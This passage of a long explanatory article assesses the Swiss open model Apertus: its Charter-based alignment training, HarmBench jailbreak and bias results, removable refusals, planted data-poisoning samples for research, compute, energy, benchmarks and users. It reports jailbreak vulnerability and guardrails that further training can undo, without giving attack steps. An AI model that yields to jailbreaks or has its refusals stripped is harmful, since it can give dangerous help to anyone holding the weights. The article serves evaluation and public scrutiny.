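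For version 1.5, the team used a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the judge and changed the method. The judge now generates feedback on how an answer could follow the Charter more closely, and the team trains Apertus to answer as it would have if given that feedback. The team also tried using Apertus to critique its own answers. This achieved a higher win rate on the Charter, 73.2% against 67.4% with the Qwen judge, but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, and the team chose Qwen. The decision was reasonable as engineering, but strange for a project whose main stated purposes include control over values.

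The new stage is also narrow. It used 8,354 safety prompts from an English dataset, and only the 8-billion-parameter model includes it. The team dropped it from the 70-billion version because mathematics scores fell, and later traced the drop to a mismatch in software settings. Public AI didn't mention this difference between the two models when it announced that version 1.5 "strengthens adherence" to the Charter. However, an earlier stage of general preference training raised Charter scores by more than 20 points in both sizes.

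### Safety and bias tests

The technical report for Apertus 1.0 includes results from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on subjects from chemical weapons to harassment, and BBQ, a test of social bias. HarmBench scores are the percentage of attempts that drew a harmful answer, so lower is better, while higher is better on BBQ.

| Model | HarmBench, all attempts | HarmBench, direct requests | BBQ |
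|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 67.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 63.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | 22.5 | 9.7 | 76.6 |
| EuroLLM 9B (fully open) | 6.0 | 3.4 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 38.8 | 24.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 12.0 | 11.6 | 78.4 |

Apertus 70B usually refuses a plain request for something harmful. It does much worse against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The team chose not to work on jailbreak resistance, arguing that anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and that whoever deploys the model should add filters. That puts a real burden on a small town hall that installs Apertus. EuroLLM is also fully open and did far better, so openness doesn't explain the weak result.

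Safety training often works worse outside English, which matters for Apertus because its makers promote it for its many languages. On LinguaSafe, a safety test in twelve languages, the 70B model's scores within each category of harm varied by less than eight points across languages. In manual checks, testers asked questions with a false medical premise, such as why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. Apertus mostly declined to confirm such claims, but did so less reliably in languages with little training data, whose speakers have the fewest alternatives.

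The bias results fit what journalists found. For Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reporters asked Apertus to describe someone who works in engineering, is single and plays video games, and it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. When asked about a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described Maria Rodriguez, a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman. It described women and gay people in emotional terms, much as ChatGPT did, but added that "every person is unique".

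Under clause 4.6 of the Charter, the model should avoid reinforcing stereotypes, so the examples show that writing a value down and training on it doesn't reliably produce the behaviour. A few prompts can't measure how common such answers are, and Swissinfo gives no counts. Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity. Ning Wang, a technology ethicist at the University of Zurich, said in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought* that transparency can expose the value choices behind a model but "cannot settle them". That seems right, and it limits what Schlag can claim for openness, because outsiders can trace a stereotype to the training data but someone still has to decide to correct it.

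### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

Schlag's public statements on safety mostly concern privacy, copyright, harmful text in the training data, and control over a model's values. His slides also list "communal red-teaming", in which outsiders look for faults such as bias and misinformation. He is not known to have publicly discussed catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, or the possibility that humans could lose control of advanced AI, though he may have done so in one of his many talks that have no transcript. The Charter's clause on power-seeking shows that the team has at least considered loss of control.

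The main safety objection to his approach is that nobody can take back released weights. The developer of a closed model can change it or block a user if the model turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders have downloaded Apertus millions of times and made more than a hundred modified versions. The team can send updates to people who accepted its use policy, but it can't force anyone to install them or delete a copy.

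The Apertus team accepts in its technical report that further training can undo any safety guardrail, and that refusals therefore can't keep dangerous knowledge from users. It responded by filtering the data before training. The filters removed opted-out websites, personal details and toxic language, but a chemistry paper can be dangerous without containing any of these.

The team therefore also tested the model's knowledge with its refusals disabled. Testers asked for instructions for makeshift chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They got fragments that included worrying ingredients, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than easily available sources. When they described procedures that experts know to be dangerous, Apertus did not identify them as ways to make a weapon. The team judged the risk acceptable. Stronger open-weight models were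 already available, so releasing Apertus 1.0 probably added little danger.

In favour of openness, Schlag argues that research into the risks of AI needs fully open models. The argument is good for some kinds of research. Besides the texts for measuring memorisation, the team planted artificial examples of data poisoning, text meant to corrupt a model, for researchers to study. That work requires access to both the data and the weights, but a developer could give vetted researchers this access without releasing the weights publicly. Schlag's wish for hospitals and cantons to run the model themselves is a stronger reason for public release, but it gives no protection against misuse.

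The reassurance about weapons rested on gaps in Apertus 1.0's knowledge, and the team is trying to make later versions more knowledgeable. The team's checks before releasing version 1.5 also covered offensive hacking. Each more capable version will need such tests before release because the team can't withdraw it afterwards.

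## Performance, energy use and the plan for later versions

Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the final training run for Apertus 1.0 took 6 million GPU-hours, and that the whole project took perhaps 10 million, including experiments. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. But on his slides, Schlag gives "4096 GPUs for 3 months", which comes to nearly 9 million GPU-hours if the chips ran without a break. At that rate, 6 million GPU-hours would have taken 61 days.

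The figures are compatible because the smaller one leaves out most of the wasted GPU time. The team explains in the technical report that this figure excludes failures, downtime, slow early runs and the time spent loading the model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), which Schlag co-wrote, reports a sustained speed of about 723 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, so 6 million is roughly what a run needs if almost nothing goes wrong.

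The project ran into many problems. A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing parts of the machine, and a faulty Nvidia software library made the largest jobs almost certain to fail at startup. Alps also serves other scientists, including weather and climate researchers, and the project sometimes interfered with their work. At one point, the centre's computers were fetching so many robots.txt files to check websites' opt-outs that the traffic resembled a cyberattack and set off alerts at internet providers. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other research groups would have lost access to outside services.

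Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing cost between $36 million for the final run alone and $100 million for the whole project, assuming commercial rates of $6 to $10 per GPU-hour. Switzerland did not pay that price, since the team used a public machine, and the estimate leaves out salaries. The other research that could have run on Alps may matter more than the dollar figure. The Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind Apertus, receives 10 million GPU-hours a year on Alps, so the first release used about a year's allocation. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about how to divide these resources.

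### Energy

The team estimates that computing for the 70B run used 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, about as much as 1,100 typical Swiss households use in a year. It assumed that 4,096 chips ran for 90 days at an average of 560 watts each. The wattage wasn't measured, but it can't be far too low, because the team capped each chip at 660 watts. At the cap, the total would have been 5.8 GWh. The estimate excludes cooling, storage, the 8B model, the experiments and all later use of the models.

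SATW's article *Compliant by design*, which draws on the ETH professor and project adviser Andreas Krause, puts the electricity bill for training at more than a million Swiss francs. This is consistent with using 5 GWh at about 20 centimes per kilowatt-hour.

Schlag has said little about energy in public. His slides list "energy-efficient algorithms" among the project's aims and describe Alps as efficient. He has also compared Alps with railway trains, which gives a fair idea of the scale. On the team's assumption, the chips training Apertus drew about 2.3 megawatts, less than half of what a powerful locomotive can draw, although a locomotive doesn't run at full power for 90 days.

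The phrase about algorithms has some support. In trials on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the team's new architecture and training method improved efficiency by 30–40%. One component was xIELU, a formula applied inside each layer of the network, which Schlag designed with his colleague Allen Huang.

The supercomputing centre runs entirely on hydropower and cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano, which it returns to the lake. This keeps direct emissions low, but it doesn't reduce electricity use. Hydropower that goes to Alps is unavailable to others on the grid, and a gas plant somewhere may have to replace it. Apertus used fairly little energy mainly because it is small compared with frontier models, and that advantage will shrink if the team builds much larger models.

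### How good the models are

On his slides, Schlag calls Apertus 1.0 "comparable and competitive" with Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, well over a year before Apertus, so he was claiming parity with an older generation. In the announcement of version 1.5 by ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026), after his remark about not competing with private frontier models, he promised, "With every release, this foundation becomes more capable."

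The 70B model scored 69.6% on MMLU and 78.1% on HellaSwag in 2025. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a man pouring batter into a hot pan. Both tests offer four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%.

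Sanders and Schneier compared these scores with those of other models available at the time. GPT-5 exceeded 92% on MMLU, and Claude 3, from early 2024, exceeded 95% on HellaSwag. Apertus was closer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. It also scored about 8% below OLMo 2, which is fully open and has fewer than half as many parameters, so openness alone can't explain the weak result. But the tests are in English, so they don't measure Apertus's ability in the other languages that make up 40% of its training text.

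Sanders and Schneier add that someone comparing answers from Apertus and GPT-5 might still prefer Apertus about a third of the time. They base this on an analysis of other models, in which people preferred the model with a 20% higher score on knowledge tests only 67% of the time. This is a rough guide to which answers people like, but it is little help to a user who needs a correct answer and can't tell which of two fluent replies is wrong.

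The comparison with Llama 3 is stronger on multilingual tests, where the team reports that Apertus beat some open-weight models. Schlag's slide titled "Apertus 8B Belongs to the Best" uses outside evaluations, including a chart from Global PIQA, which tests physical common sense in more than 100 languages. The comparison is generous to Apertus on other tests, such as ToxiGen, which measures whether a model can recognise implied hostility in English text. In the team's own results, Llama 3.3 70B scored 87.4 and Apertus 70B scored 70.3. The smaller Apertus did better than the larger one, with 80.2.

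Version 1.5 improved on nearly every benchmark the team ran, according to its technical report. The 8B version leads fully open models of its size on knowledge, following instructions and cultural questions. It also follows instructions better than every open-weight model in the comparison. An optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, raises its mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The team makes no similar claims for the 70B model in the report's summary. Swissinfo found in the team's published benchmarks that the 70B model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

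*Apertus-v1.5-8B*, Swiss AI's page for the model on Hugging Face, is therefore too favourable to the larger version when it describes the family as performing comparably to "other models of similar size". Swiss AI concedes in the technical report that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities".

Comparing Apertus with today's best models is harder, because many of the tests that the team uses are now too easy for them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a guide to how that firm ranks models, lists even MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among its "legacy evaluations". None of the nine tests in the firm's current main index appears on the benchmark list the team published with version 1.5. A gap of about 22 points on MMLU in 2025 therefore gives little idea of how far Apertus trails now, particularly on long tasks that a model must carry out on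 its own.

### The critics and the reply

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it could not answer basic questions. In *Apertus tested*, Christian Winkler gave a more careful verdict on the 70B model for the German technology publisher Heise. Asked about Heise, Apertus gave the wrong founding date and mixed correct and incorrect details about its magazines. It also counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one. Language models process tokens, not letters, so counting letters is a poor guide to their usefulness. The errors about Heise matter more because people ask chatbots about companies.

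The results in smaller languages were mixed. Apertus explained an algorithm in excellent French and replied in Friulian, a language of north-eastern Italy. In Ladin, spoken in the Dolomites, it kept repeating the same sentences about algae. It translated a text into Romansh well but did not understand when asked its name in that language. Winkler suspected that it had been trained on too little text in the rarer languages.

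Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His estimate is credible because his company has a commercial interest in the model doing well, and so has little reason to exaggerate the lag. It is also close to the lag of nearly three years suggested by the comparison with GPT-3.5.

Apertus's defenders reply that such comparisons overlook its purpose. In Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*, Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, said the institutions had not built "a Swiss ChatGPT" and that websites offering Apertus as a chatbot had caused confusion. Like Lavrovsky and Schlag, he described Apertus as a base for others to adapt.

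The reply is only partly fair. The team trained versions of Apertus to hold conversations and wrote instructions for using them as a chatbot, so people could reasonably judge Apertus as one. Adapting a weak model can improve it without closing the gap with stronger models, since a company can adapt Qwen just as easily. The argument is strongest where Apertus offers something its rivals lack, such as documented training data or good Romansh translation.

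Tests by the Zurich digital agency Liip are harder to dismiss, because Liip tried Apertus in an adapted product. Its ZüriCityGPT answers residents' questions from official sources that a separate search system finds and passes to the model. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. But it still lags behind commercial models in faithfulness, which is how fully the sources support every part of an answer. Liip considers this the most important criterion and has not used Apertus in client projects.

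Some of the errors came from other parts of the system. ZüriCityGPT gave an inaccurate figure for Zurich's population partly because the search system had not picked the most recent source. Liip is more positive about internal use. Its own project assistant now runs on Apertus 1.5, and Liip praises the assistant's ability to search code histories and issue trackers and draft a work ticket. The company does not yet trust Apertus to answer residents' questions, probably because a resident may act on a wrong answer from the city, whereas a colleague can correct a bad ticket before it does harm.

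### Who uses it

The best-documented uses fit the model's strengths. Ticino's translation service has to handle languages such as Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton's migration office benefits most, and Artificialy's Damiano Binaghi told Swissinfo that the office's needs are "almost the perfect embodiment" of what Apertus does well. The canton uses a version trained further for translation, and Schlag and his colleagues say Apertus is meant to be adapted in this way.

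Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical language models. AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus because, Leslie Teo told Swissinfo, researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. The Basel news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to prepare a daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. In *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, the EPFL AI Center reports that Current AI, an international initiative for public AI, built a prototype on Apertus in seven weeks.

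These examples show that organisations can adapt Apertus, but not how many do so or how much they rely on it. Schlag's slides give 1.8 million downloads by the end of 2025, more than 2.2 million by April and more than 2.7 million by May, and the total passed four million by September. Download counts can overstate use, because an automated system may fetch the same model every time it starts, or understate it, because a single copy can serve thousands of people. According to Anchisi, the Proton partnership gave researchers feedback from real-world use "for the first time", so the team had little direct information of its own during the first year.

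### Version 1.5 against the plan

In November 2025, Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the team aimed to release version 1.5 in spring 2026. It was still in training in May and came out on 24 July, a delay of a month or two, which is minor for a project of this kind. The technical report, which the team had promised within "the coming weeks", followed in October. The release contained most of what Schlag had described. He had said it would handle images and "perhaps" audio, and it handles both. It can also process up to 262,144 tokens of text at once, four times as many as its predecessor.

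The team added images using the approach Schlag had outlined. Software divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each square with one of 131,072 codes. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, which the model processes like words. Audio takes 40 tokens per second. The team chose image software that needs only a quarter as many tokens as an earlier version but preserves less detail, especially in charts, medical images and documents. The loss in medical images is a drawback because the project lists health among its priorities. Despite the loss in documents, the team ranks document understanding among the new models' strengths.

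The team spent most of its effort extending the old models. It trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens, but only about 55% of these were text. This added about 1.1 trillion tokens of new text, compared with 15 trillion in the first run. Better post-training therefore probably explains much of the improvement in following instructions.

Schlag had also promised that Apertus would get better at agentic work, which means carrying out tasks in several steps with outside tools. Binaghi told Swissinfo that Apertus had made considerable progress here but was still behind other open-weight models. Version 1.5 can't use tools in thinking mode, so users have to choose between the two.

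### Apertus Mini and Apertus 2.0

In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models that demonstrate two ways of making AI cheaper to run. One is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. The other is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Ordinary training teaches the small model only that "The capital of Switzerland is" was followed by "Bern". Distillation also teaches it the probabilities that the large model gave to other words, such as a higher one for "Zurich" than for "banana".

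Schlag's plans for Apertus 2.0 rely on distillation. On his May slides, he writes that distillation should make training small models ten times more efficient. The large model would be "up to a magnitude larger" than Apertus 1.0, or about 700 billion parameters, with stronger performance at the "same deployment costs". Its stated purpose is to reduce the gap with leading open-weight models. Private companies make most of those models, so Apertus competes with these companies, though not with their best models.

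The team could hardly train a conventional model of that size on its current allocation. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model ten times as large, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would need about 60 million GPU-hours, or six years of the Swiss AI Initiative's annual allocation on Alps. Schlag probably means a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. That would reduce the computation per token and could explain the claim about deployment costs.

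But such a model still needs all its weights in memory. At 16 bits each, 700 billion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the current 70B model. A large cloud provider could spread the cost of the hardware over many users. A canton that wants to keep sensitive documents on its own server would find it much harder to run the model, and would probably have to use one of the distilled models instead.

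The schedule has already slipped. In May, Schlag said version 2.0 would come "later this year". In July, Public AI told users to expect it in "months, not years". By September, according to Swissinfo, the official roadmap listed it for 2027, and in late November the project's website still listed 1.5 as the current version.

Release timing affects privacy as well as performance. The team provides no output filter for version 1.5. It has promised to handle requests to delete personal data by updating its training filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, so another release is due by late January 2027, whether or not version 2.0 is ready.

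Regular releases are hard to sustain at a university because, as Schlag complained to Sanders and Schneier, maintenance earns little academic credit. Turnover in the team is consistent with this, as only six of the 17 core team members for the first release are in the 23-person core team for version 1.5. Some of the others still contribute, and doctoral students leave universities anyway, so the turnover doesn't prove that poor incentives drove people out. But a public service depends on people whose careers benefit from moving on to something new. Supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, which could take over some of the maintenance.
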